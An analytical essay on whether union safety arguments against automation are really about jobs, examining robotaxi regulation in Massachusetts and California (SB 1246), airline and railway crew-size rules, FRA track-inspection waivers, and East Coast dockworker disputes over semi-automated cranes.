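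The public learned of this only when The Boston Globe reported it on 30 November. Summarising the Globe's story in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, Wilkins (2026) says the governor's office gave way because of opposition from the App Drivers Union. The decision came out of private meetings, before any legislator had to vote, rather than from the mass protest the headline suggests. Paley told the Globe that hearing from labour, employers and communities was "essential to shaping policies". Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, pointed out that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

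The App Drivers Union had unusual influence that spring. Massachusetts voters had given ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise in 2024, and in May 2026 the state certified their union, the first of its kind in the country. Healey, who was running for re-election, celebrated on the State House steps with leaders of the union's nearly 70,000 new members, while someone behind her held a sign reading "Human Drivers Only". When reporters asked about the sign, Healey did not mention jobs. She said driverless cars involved "real issues of public safety, weather, and a whole host of things", according to MASSterList, a political newsletter.

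The job motive was probably decisive in removing the provision. Paley, the official who proposed it, believed that the safety evidence favoured the cars, and no report suggests that he had changed his mind. The labour leaders who stopped it spoke mainly about jobs. A legislator concerned mainly about snow, a reasonable worry in Boston, could have asked for winter tests or a ban on driving in storms. The unions' own bill required a person in the vehicle regardless of the weather or the crash record. It is much less certain that driverless taxis would have become legal without the unions, because the industry's bill had made no progress for a year and an economic development bill can lose a controversial provision at any stage.

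Drivers' unions rallied against Waymo again in October, and several groups testified to a transportation committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*). Washington DC had a similar debate in November, when a bill to allow driverless vehicles failed in a council committee. Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, describes activists and council members debating both job losses and public safety.

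### What Waymo's safety record can show

Paley's argument depends on a comparison between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers. He cited Waymo's own data, which doesn't make them wrong, but the result depends heavily on choices the company makes. The human drivers have to be on the same kinds of street at the same hours, because the risk per mile differs between a city street at night and a motorway. A badly chosen set of human drivers could make robotaxis look safer than they are. Counting every minor crash would make them look worse than they are, because people leave many such crashes unreported while autonomous-vehicle companies must report theirs to the federal regulator.

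Deaths are again too rare to settle the comparison. By the same calculation as for trucks, even if Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 61.5 million miles it drove in California, that would rule out only a rate above about five per 100 million miles, more than three times the rate for trucks with human drivers. Injuries are common enough to allow a useful comparison sooner, although *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Transportation, counts only minor injuries in 183 of the 218 injury crashes that companies had reported nationwide.

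If Waymo's figures are accurate, each year of delay in New York or Boston means injuries that the cars would have prevented, and Paley's vaccine comparison is fair. But a crash rate doesn't capture many of the problems cities complain about. *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now* (Sayers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis in 2026 after they repeatedly entered closed construction zones. Jalopnik mentions one that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and others that drove into oncoming traffic. Supporters of regulation in California also cite cars that drove through police standoffs, passed school buses illegally, ran over fire hoses and injured children.

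A few of these incidents were crashes, and some others came close. Blocking an ambulance can also harm a patient elsewhere by delaying treatment, even if nobody in or near the robotaxi is hurt, and no crash database records that harm. San Francisco's county transportation agency told state regulators in January 2023 that unplanned stops had lasted from minutes to hours. It thought the reports covered only a fraction of them, because many happened late at night and few people would think to call 911 about a stopped robotaxi. A robotaxi can therefore have an excellent crash record and still obstruct the fire service. A person in the driver's seat would solve that problem, but so might someone who can reach the car quickly or move it remotely.

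### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power across San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, often in traffic lanes and intersections. One car may account for several of these stops. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

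The blackout became the main argument for S.B. 1246, a bill by State Senator Dave Cortese. It was sponsored by the California branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which represents public employees among others and has helped ride-hailing drivers to organise. Unlike A.B. 316, the bill accepted that the cars would have no driver on board. It dealt with the workers who support the cars: remote drivers, remote assistants, and local incident technicians, who go to a stalled car in person.

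Senator Dave Cortese presented the bill entirely as a safety measure. In *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from his office, he said that "the pace of deployment is outstripping the pace of oversight". SEIU's letter of support listed the blackout and the other incidents but did not mention jobs. Firefighters and highway patrol officers supported the bill, as did the Teamsters and the transit unions. Most opponents were vehicle makers, technology companies and chambers of commerce, but they also included the United Spinal Association, a disability group.

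The industry's best objection came from the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which wanted the Legislature to see how an earlier law worked before adding more requirements. That law, A.B. 1777 of 2024, required companies to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds and to put a two-way voice link in each car, but these duties took effect only on 1 July 2026, six months after the blackout. The 30-second rule would have dealt with the 53-minute wait, but it would not necessarily have cleared the streets, since a company can answer every call promptly and still have too few people to move the cars.

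### How many cars can one person watch?

The number of remote staff was the most disputed part of the bill. The March 2026 version would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). By May the ratio was one to five. The Assembly Committee on Transportation reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If all 3,000 were running, Waymo would need 600 assistants at one to five and 1,000 at one to three.

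These are upper limits, because the committee did not know how many of the cars ran at once, and a Californian rule would presumably have covered only those in California. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time people. At most, the ratio of one assistant to five cars would have increased the number of jobs from roughly 300 to 2,500. It would still have left most drivers unprotected, since one assistant would be doing the work of five drivers.

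The committee compared the ratio with *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study by Bogg and Birrell of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise by watching, without steering or stepping in. Supervisors understood the situation and made decisions best with five vehicles. Bogg and Birrell recommended five to seven, and found that people could handle up to nine for a short time before they began to miss things. With only three, supervisors tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a fault and taking control from the software unnecessarily.

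The study supports the ratio in the May bill surprisingly well, but it counts against SEIU's original figure, which would have made supervision worse. The union probably chose that figure because it wanted as many people as possible supervising the cars, either for the jobs or on the natural assumption that more supervisors would be safer.

The study also probably doesn't apply to Waymo's assistants. Bogg and Birrell's supervisors watched their vehicles continuously, while a remote assistant waits for a car to request help. Waymo told Congress that its assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". The number of assistants needed depends on how often cars request help and how long each request takes. Suppose each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour and each request takes a minute. That would keep 50 assistants busy, so 70 would usually be enough. Now suppose that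 1,593 requests arrive at once and each takes five minutes. The last car would be stopped for almost two hours with 70 assistants, compared with about 15 minutes with 600.

On these invented but plausible numbers, Waymo could have enough staff every day of the year except the one that matters most to a fire chief. A fixed ratio is a crude way to prepare for that day. The company would have to pay hundreds of people who would have little to do the rest of the time, and the ratio takes no account of software that learns to cross an intersection with dead traffic lights. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, criticised the bill in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* for setting arbitrary mandates instead of performance standards. The ratio is the clearest example of such a mandate. A limit on how long a car may block the road addresses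 the danger directly and lets the company decide whether to meet it with people or with better software.

### What the committee removed and the law kept

In June the Assembly Committee on Transportation asked Cortese to remove the ratio. The committee argued in its analysis that research suggested one person could safely handle more than five vehicles, that the technology would keep improving, and that legislators should first see whether companies met the 30-second rule. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the supervisors in Bogg and Birrell's study could manage at most nine vehicles even for short periods, which is far fewer than 43.

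The committee also objected to the rule that all remote staff and technicians must hold a Californian driving licence. Only state residents can get one, so the rule would have excluded workers elsewhere in the country, and the committee warned that the US Supreme Court is often sceptical of such residency rules. The committee added that remote assistants don't drive. Waymo was using remote staff in the Philippines, and SEIU's reply is the plainest statement of the job motive in the record. According to the committee, the union argued that because the vehicles replace human operators in the United States, the new jobs they create should be in the United States too.

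SB 1246 passed the Assembly 65 to 11 and the Senate 28 to 7, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which contains no staffing ratio.

| Provision | March 2026 | May 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | At least 1 for every 3 robotaxis | At least 1 for every 5 | No ratio, but enough staff to respond immediately when a car needs support |
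| Where they work | In the US, with a Californian licence | Same | Only remote drivers must be in the US, with a licence valid in California |
| Technician at the scene | Within 10 minutes | Within a maximum time set by the DMV | Immediate dispatch, with DMV guidelines on reasonable times |
| Moving a stalled car | Emergency steering wheel | Override to put the car in neutral or switch it off | Remote staff must be able to free or switch off cars without manual controls |

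Most of the bill's surviving provisions support oversight. Companies must tell cities when an outage affects their fleets and report response times every quarter, and the DMV must publish the results for each manufacturer. According to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from San Francisco's transportation agency, SFCTA, a company may have to pay up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. The bill's critics wanted this kind of performance standard. The duty to respond immediately lapses if wider telecommunications failures outside the company's control cut off the cars. This exception may weaken the law where it is needed most, because a large enough blackout could also take down the mobile network.

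Other provisions are easier to explain as job protection. The findings justify keeping remote staff in the United States as a way to avoid signal delays, but the law allows a remote driver in Maine to operate a car in San Diego and bars one in Tijuana, who would be much closer. Knowledge of American roads is a better reason, though a test could check for it. The findings extend their reasoning to people who only give the cars remote input, but the binding rule covers only remote drivers. Remote assistants can therefore stay in the Philippines, so the law does little to bring back the jobs the union had asked for.

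The rule on technicians is a similar case. A contractor supplying them had to employ at least 50, which would have excluded small towing firms that might be nearest to a stalled car. In *SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called this standard "seemingly arbitrary" as a safety measure but thought it would create jobs. The signed law keeps the threshold and adds an alternative for contractors that use towing firms with public contracts. In the law's opening findings, the Legislature names the displacement of transport workers as a concern and their protection as an aim.

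The wish to protect jobs contributed to S.B. 1246 but was probably not decisive for its emergency rules. Stalled cars had already led to A.B. 1777 two years earlier, and after the blackout firefighters and city officials had their own reasons to want further rules. SEIU's influence is clearest in the ratio and the licence rule, but legislators removed the ratio and cut back the licence rule. The union kept supporting the bill after these changes. *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* (2026), from its northern Californian branch, SEIU 1021, still called the bill "landmark legislation" when it passed the Assembly. The union may have taken what it could get, but the amended bill offered little to a sponsor that wanted only jobs.

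## Crew size on trains and in airliners

California legislators spent a few months on how many robotaxis one person should watch. Airlines and railways have argued with their unions for decades about a similar number, crew size. In both industries the unions said a smaller crew would be more dangerous, and a public body had to judge whether they were right. Three outsiders settled the question for airlines in four months in 1981. The federal railway agency took up the question for trains in 2013 and has since reversed itself twice.

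### The third seat in the cockpit

In August 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified a new jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, to fly with a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, wanted a third person in the cockpit. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, the government appointed a panel to review the decision following an agreement with the union that averted a walkout on 2 March 1981.

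President Ronald Reagan chose the three members on 5 March. The chairman, John McLucas, ran a satellite business and had earlier headed both the Air Force and the FAA. Fred Drinkwater managed aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Howard Leaf was the Air Force's inspector general; both had long experience of flying jets. None of them worked for an airline, a manufacturer or a union, although McLucas was reviewing an agency he had once led. They had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the airliners due to follow it, including the Boeing 757 and 767. They held ten days of public hearings, rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights and borrowed specialists from NASA and the Air Force.

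The dispute was already old, according to the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). In 1948, after a series of accidents, federal regulators ordered every airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off to carry a flight engineer, who looked after the engines and systems. Pilots and engineers then disagreed over which of them should fill the third seat. A federal board settled one such dispute in the pilots' favour in 1961, and labour action spread to other airlines. That quarrel was about jobs, since both unions agreed that the seat should be filled.

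The FAA dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began judging each new aircraft by its cockpit workload. It approved the first DC-9 for two people that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. After that, the third seat on a 737 depended on union contracts. In 1970, arbitrators gave United Air Lines' pilots a three-person crew for the length of one contract because they thought it would help safety while the aircraft was new, and three other airlines followed. *Aviation's Safeguard*, by the pilots' union ALPA, says instead that Boeing itself required three people on the first 737s, partly because of union policy. The FAA's 1967 approval suggests that the policy mattered more than any requirement of the aircraft.

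### What the panel compared

Both sides gave the panel accident studies, but the panel trusted neither side's conclusions. Boeing claimed that jets with two-person crews had the better record. ALPA objected that Boeing had put wide-body jets, which had more accidents, in the three-person group, but ALPA then added old propeller aircraft to the two-person group. The FAA had also found a lower accident rate for two-person crews. When the panel applied the FAA's rules for leaving out irrelevant accidents, it removed 50 that the agency had kept, and the two-person rate came out slightly higher.

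The panel then built its own database of 230 accidents on scheduled US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. It classed 74 of them as crew-related because official investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–80 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
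| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the gap between 2.86 and 6.28 was statistically significant. Most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, and a third crew member can do little about turbulence. The panel preferred rates per departure because most accidents happen near airports, and this choice affected the comparison. Per hour, crew-related accidents were about 65 percent more common with two people than with three, though the panel did not find that difference significant either.

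These rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. The two-person rate per departure is 0.84 times the three-person rate, and the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √(1/23 + 1/51), or 0.25. The 95 percent range for the true ratio runs from about 0.5 to 1.4, so two-person crews could have had half the crew-related accident rate of three-person crews or a rate 40 percent higher. The panel was right to call the two records statistically indistinguishable, but its accident figures alone cannot support its judgment that crews of two were "at least as safe".

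Some other evidence favoured the union. In a confidential reporting system, two-person crews appeared to report straying from their assigned altitude more often. The third crew member was the first to see the other aircraft in 37 percent of the near-collisions that a three-person crew noticed in time to act. The panel set these reports aside because they were voluntary and unverified, and because its staff often had to guess the crew size. It also found that aircraft with three-person crews had more near-collisions, 25 per million departures against 15 for those with two-person crews. Accident investigators' files couldn't resolve the matter because the investigators hadn't considered crew size as a cause in any of them.

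The panel also relied on certification tests. Crews of two had flown the DC-9-80 on a simulated airline schedule in busy airspace, by day and night, and every evaluator thought the workload acceptable. ALPA pointed out that the pilots had made numerous errors even though the workload never became high, and asked for simulator tests of harder situations. The panel unanimously found that a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety". But it recommended several measures pilots had asked for, such as including working airline pilots in certification teams, testing aircraft with combinations of broken equipment, and shielding crews from distractions.

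McLucas and colleagues wrote that it was as mistaken to think the union cared only about jobs as to think the airlines cared only about profit. They argued that pilots had no interest in ruining their employers with unnecessary costs. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a union can gain many jobs before an airline goes bankrupt. A better reason to believe the pilots were sincere is that people usually trust the arrangement they know. Pilots who flew in crews of three tended to doubt that two were safe, while those who flew in crews of two tended to think they were.

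The Christian Science Monitor reported that the decision was a blow to ALPA. The union later accepted two-person crews, and now says it did so only after rigorous tests had proved them safe. It now defends two pilots, the crew size airlines had argued for, as the standard.

### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers and regulators have since considered having only one pilot at the controls for some or all of a flight. In extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise while the other rested, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly alone for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying both ideas in 2021, without a request from pilots' unions. On its project page, EASA cites technological progress, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and the needs of the industry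 as reasons for the research.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the risks of flying with one pilot for EASA on behalf of Dutch and German aerospace research centres. Their research could not sufficiently show that one pilot was as safe as two in present cockpits. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists risks they could not reduce enough, including a pilot falling ill, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of a colleague to check for mistakes. Its headline goes too far, since AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) describes a need for more research and new technology. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor a pilot's health and detect security threats before it will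 reconsider.

The pilots' unions welcomed the result and asked for more. In a paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, the international pilots' federation IFALPA doubted whether the new risks could ever be managed well enough, whereas EASA's list of missing equipment implies that they might be.

ALPA's best-known figure is its white paper estimate that when pilots step in after a malfunction, 99.9994 percent of malfunctions end without an accident. ALPA credits this to teams of at least two pilots. But airliners already have at least two pilots, so the figure includes no single-pilot crews for comparison. It measures the value of having pilots, which few people dispute, but not how much the second pilot adds.

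Controlled comparisons test the effect of crew size more directly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NASA's Langley Research Center and the FAA observed pilots in three crew arrangements, hoping to find automation that would help two-pilot crews and eventually allow smaller ones. ALPA's summary of the research reports that two-pilot crews kept to the flight path better than reduced or single crews. The union chose which studies to summarise, but its conclusion agrees with that of the European researchers, whose jobs were not at stake.

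### Two people on a train

American railways cut the average train crew from about five in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The engineer drives, while the conductor is responsible for the crew and cars and deals with breakdowns. The main source for later events is the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling with a long dissent.

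In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety in the United States, asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety, but the committee's working group couldn't agree. In 2016 the FRA still proposed requiring at least two people on most trains, while admitting that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger ones.

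The FRA relied instead on two oil-train accidents, one at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and one in North Dakota, and on six research reports. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size contributed to the Quebec accident. In North Dakota the trains had crews of two and three, and the FRA argued that several people could respond better after the crash. The research described how engineers and conductors think and work together, how tired they become and how new equipment adds to their tasks. None of the reports compared accident rates by crew size.

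The FRA withdrew the proposal in 2019, under President Donald Trump. It said that the statistics were still missing, called the link between the two accidents and one-person crews "tangential at best", and warned that a crew rule would hold back automation. It also tried to override state laws that set minimum crews, which was a legal mistake because it went much further than declining to regulate. In 2021 another appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the withdrawal. The agency had gone from proposing a minimum of two to "imposing a maximum one person train-crew rule", according to the opinion quoted in FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*.

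Under President Joe Biden, the FRA proposed a two-person rule again in 2022 and adopted it in April 2024. More than 98.5 percent of some 13,500 public comments were in favour, which mostly reflects how well the unions organised. SMART-TD, which describes itself as the largest railway union in North America, later congratulated its members when their comments came up in court.

Smaller railways that had already run one-person trains for two years may continue, even with hazardous cargo. Other smaller railways may start if they carry no hazardous cargo. They have to notify the FRA and fit an alerter, a device that stops the train if the engineer stops responding. The largest railways need special approval, for which they must submit a risk assessment and persuade the agency that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two.

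The FRA gave several new reasons in 2024. Some freight trains had grown to nearly three miles long. The rate of accidents caused by human error had risen more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022. Positive train control, a system that brakes a train automatically to prevent certain collisions and derailments, still sometimes failed and could not do all of a conductor's work. The agency also reread the six reports and decided that it had given them too little weight in 2019. One engineer commented that a conductor had run out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a child off the track after the horn and bell had failed.

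The accident trend is the weakest of these reasons. Most American trains had at least two people on board throughout the decade, so human error was rising among crews of two. A second person may have prevented a larger rise, but the trend can't show that. The engineer's story is better evidence because it describes something a second person did that a lone engineer probably could not have done, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

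On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority held that an agency may act before accidents happen and does not need robust statistics if it explains itself reasonably. Major railway accidents are rare, so waiting for proof could mean waiting for disasters. Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting, wrote that the FRA had reached the opposite conclusion from largely the same evidence. Even the study behind the claim about longer trains dated from May 2019 and covered the years up to 2017. Branch also criticised the agency's cost estimate of $6.6 million over ten years, which left out wages because the big railways already used two-person crews. Railways had told the FRA that lost savings would be the largest cost.

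The ruling left the rule in force. The National Taxpayers Union, which had filed a brief for the railways, notes in its critical account, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, that Democratic presidents appointed the two judges in the majority and Trump appointed the dissenter. But the Trump administration defended the rule in court, and the engineers' union, BLET, thanked the administration for its "commitment to two-person crews".

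### Finding track defects by eye and by machine

The rail industry has had a similar argument about the people who inspect track. Federal rules written in 1971 require a visual inspection of most busy track twice a week. Inspectors walk the line or drive along it in a truck fitted with rail wheels. Automated systems measure the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails and whether they are level, and some do so from a train with no inspector aboard.

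BNSF Railway told the FRA that its geometry cars had found 64,657 geometry defects while covering 97 percent fewer miles than its visual inspections, according to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. In 2019, automated systems accounted for 99.5 percent of the geometry defects that BNSF identified.

BNSF's percentages count only geometry defects, the kind these machines measure. The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), the track workers' union and part of the Teamsters, argues that experienced inspectors notice other things, especially at switches. The percentages have no bearing on that claim. Machines and inspectors may complement each other, and if so the useful question is how many visual inspections a railway can drop after adding the machines.

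The FRA began to test less frequent visual inspections in 2018, but several railways never went below the legal minimum, so their results could not show what fewer inspections would do. In January 2021 the agency let BNSF inspect less often on some routes. Under Biden it refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern and ended the other trials. A working group met 11 times before giving up on a consensus. BNSF, CSX and Union Pacific sued over the delays, according to FreightWaves' *Railroads ask federal courts to order FRA to take action*.

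In October 2024 the FRA proposed requiring railways that use automated inspection to ensure that it eliminated no jobs, according to Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*. This is unusually direct job protection for a safety agency. Critics called it featherbedding, or keeping more workers than a job needs. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports the railways' reply that machines find so many more defects that they create repair work, which former inspectors could do.

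After Trump returned to office, the Association of American Railroads asked to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. Democratic senators objected in a letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), that supported new technology but warned against relying on it too heavily. Their concern is related to automation complacency, in which supervisors pay less attention when a machine is nearly always right.

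On 5 December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request, for five years. Railways may cut visual inspections to one a week if they measure the track's geometry at least once a month. The track must average no more than 2.0 machine-detected defects per 100 miles, and no more than 0.1 serious enough to lower its permitted speed by two classes or more. A railway that exceeds either limit must return to two visual inspections a week until it has fixed the problem. The industry had wanted up to 72 hours to deal with ordinary defects, but the agency allowed 24. The agency also required monthly data, which it will publish, and said it would consider further cuts after a year.

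The track workers' union, BMWED, called the waiver narrow and claimed credit for its conditions, writing that "BMWED members forced those limits into place." The FRA's account only partly supports this. The agency acknowledged that the number of inspections was the most common worry in the comments, but it took the defect limits and repair times from BNSF's existing waiver, and once a week had been the usual inspection frequency in its trials. The waiver also did not stay narrow. According to BMWED, Union Pacific's and BNSF's plans covered about 26,000 miles of track. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports that CSX planned to add another 4,500 miles from July 2026.

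### Applying the four tests

On the record, the unions argued mainly from safety. SMART-TD came closest to combining safety with job protection when it spoke of "our safety and our families' security". The clearest statement about jobs came from the FRA, in its 2024 proposal on track inspection. A bad safety record could not have been the reason for that statement, because giving a replaced inspector other work doesn't help the machine find more defects.

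The pilots of 1981 did better on the data test than the other unions. ALPA conceded that a third person in the cockpit might one day be unnecessary, and it eventually accepted two. IFALPA's position on single-pilot flying is less open to evidence. The train rule lets railways apply to run smaller crews, though they told the court that its standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The court found no support for that claim, but it has yet to be tested by real applications. The track waiver does best, with numerical limits, an end date and a yearly review. An amendment published by the House Transportation Committee would instead bar waivers for any inspection method that fails to detect every kind of unsafe defect. Judging by BNSF's geometry figures, visual inspection would also fail that standard.

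The evidence on hazard counts against requiring a third crew member on the 737. Two people flew the DC-9 through the same airspace, and by 1979 only United and Western still used three on the 737. One arbitrator did base a decision on hazard, however, allowing Aloha Airlines a crew of two in 1971 because it flew in fair weather and light traffic. The evidence on the train rule is mixed. The rule is strictest for the largest railways, which run the longest trains but also employ many of the union members whose jobs could go. Small railways may keep hauling hazardous cargo with one person, although that danger prompted the rule. Since the 1970s, the FRA has let the Long Island Rail Road inspect track by eye once a week, with staffed geometry cars as a supplement. The agency evidently accepted fewer visual inspections on a commuter railway decades before the freight dispute.

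Bargains over crew size are easiest to find in airliners. Frontier Airlines' pilots agreed in 1976 to a contract that removed the third pilot from the 737, and a presidential board ended a strike at Wien, another airline, in 1979 by getting both sides to accept two pilots. The aircraft had not changed, though the pilots may have become more confident in it after several years. Even so, a safety objection that ends with a contract or a strike settlement was at least partly about the terms of work.

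Concern for jobs was probably decisive in keeping the third seat on the 737 through the 1970s, because the FAA had already approved a crew of two and only contracts required more. It did not decide EASA's 2025 finding, which came from researchers pursuing an idea that the industry wanted. For trains, it was probably decisive in 2024, although less clearly. The FRA had its own reason to consider a rule after Lac-Mégantic, and firefighters and local officials worried separately about blocked crossings and emergencies. But the agency had earlier dropped the idea on much the same evidence, and the proposal seems unlikely to have survived without the unions. Concern for jobs also helped shape the 2024 proposal on track inspection, but it was not decisive in 2025, when the FRA cut inspections over the union's objections.

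### Why the cockpit question stayed settled

The 1981 panel could compare aircraft with two-person crews, which had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, with three-person aircraft flying under the same rules and in the same airspace. Even that record left a wide margin of uncertainty, but it ruled out two-person crews being several times as dangerous. No such record exists for one-person trains on the big American railways, which run all their main-line trains with two or more people. The FRA was therefore able to treat the lack of evidence as a reason not to regulate in 2019 and as a reason for caution in 2024.

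Who made the decision also mattered. The 1981 panel heard from pilots, airlines and manufacturers, but none of them had a vote. The FRA twice gave its hardest questions to an advisory committee that includes both railways and unions, and both times the committee's working groups failed to agree. The FRA then had to decide for itself. Its leaders change with the president, and courts review only whether its reasoning was reasonable, so a judge can uphold a crew rule without deciding whether it makes trains safer.

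Changes of government explain only part of the train dispute. The FRA tightened its position on track inspection under Biden and loosened it under Trump. Its position on crew size also changed with the government until 2024, but Trump's administration then defended a rule much like the one it had rejected in his first term. Government lawyers often defend rules they inherit, so the administration may not have changed its mind. Still, its defense of the rule suggests that two-person crews had become politically harder to oppose, although no new accident data had appeared to explain the change.

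A panel on train crews would need better records before it could do what McLucas and colleagues did. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board urged the FRA to record how many people were in the controlling cab in each accident, since the existing form counted only those on the train. The 2024 rule should supply some of the missing evidence, because it requires railways with special approval for one-person crews to file annual safety data. But that depends on the largest railways thinking it worthwhile to apply and on the FRA approving some applications.

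## Cranes on the US East and Gulf Coast docks

Airline and railway unions argued that smaller crews were dangerous. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts faced a similar question about how many cranes one person may run, but they hardly mentioned danger. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), said openly that it wanted to keep jobs. In early 2025 it won a contract, running to September 2030, that bans some machines and sets a minimum crew for others. Most of the safety arguments came from the employers, who offered little evidence for them.

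### What a yard crane does alone

A container terminal moves steel boxes between ships and the trucks or trains that carry them inland. Ship-to-shore cranes on the quay lift the boxes off a ship, and vehicles take them to a yard. The dispute was mostly about the yard cranes, which stack the boxes and later lift them onto the trucks that come to collect them.

On a conventional yard crane, an operator in a cab steers every move. A semi-automated crane makes part of each move by itself, and a remote operator finishes it. In *The ILA's Fight Against Automation*, an essay he wrote as the union's executive vice president, Dennis Daggett put the automated share of the work at 95 percent. The crane lifts, carries and stores a box with nobody at the controls, and an operator steps in only for the last six feet, when the box comes down onto a truck.

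The operator does this over a video link, so an employer can assign one person to several cranes, as Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains. If the last 5 percent of the work also takes 5 percent of the time, an operator with six cranes would be busy 30 percent of the time, and two or more cranes would need attention at once only about 3 percent of the time. Six conventional cranes would need at least six people.

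The cranes also save land because they can stack nine containers side by side, while the usual rubber-tyred cranes stack six. Daggett asked why manufacturers couldn't design a human-operated crane that packs containers as tightly. An appendix to the eventual contract supports the idea that they could, describing how operators with cameras and anti-sway controls can work with two-inch gaps.

According to Cello Square, these cranes were first used in the United States at a terminal in Portsmouth, Virginia, that opened in 2007. The ILA could not stop them under its contract at the time. Daggett wrote that employers had promised thousands of jobs there, but that the terminal instead became a model for cutting jobs elsewhere.

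### Container royalties

Dockworkers had already been through one major change in technology, the shipping container, which allowed shippers to pack cargo away from the docks using workers outside the union. In 1960 a board of arbitrators ordered New York's shipping employers to pay into a fund for each ton of cargo that other workers loaded into or unloaded from containers away from the pier. The rate was 35 cents a ton on conventional ships and a dollar on ships largely fitted for containers. Either side could ask for a new rate if the effect of containers on employment changed.

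These payments, called container royalties, still exist. The *Master Contract* between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents the shipping lines and terminal operators, reprints the 1960 award. Two royalties of a dollar a ton each go to workers as extra pay, while others fund health care. The union also has a stake in the royalties, since it takes 10 percent of them in dues, compared with 0.9 percent of ordinary pay, according to Labor Notes.

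The royalties compensated dockworkers for lost work but did not preserve it. By Daggett's count, the dock workforce in New York and New Jersey shrank from 50,000 to 4,500 after containers arrived. He asked whether only 450 would remain in another 10 to 15 years. The 450 figure is rhetorical rather than a forecast, but it helps explain why the union wanted guaranteed positions as well as money.

### From the strike to the agreement

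The previous contract, set out in USMX and ILA's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* (2018), already banned equipment "devoid of human interaction". It allowed semi-automated equipment only after both sides had agreed on staffing. In June 2024 the ILA stopped talks on a new contract because an Alabama terminal was using a gate that processed containers without workers, gCaptain reported.

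The contract expired at the end of September, and the union struck from Maine to Texas for three days, its first coastwide strike since 1977. Fortune (2025) put the number of strikers at 45,000. They went back to work after employers agreed to raise pay by 62 percent over six years. But the two sides still had to agree on automation by 15 January 2025 for the truce to hold.

Talks broke down again in November. The ILA said managers had introduced a semi-automation plan after assuring the union that they would not pursue one. USMX replied that it wanted only to keep using equipment that the existing contract allowed. Each accused the other of changing the terms, and both complaints had some merit. The employers wanted more of the cranes, while the union wanted to take back its earlier concessions on them, according to Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday*.

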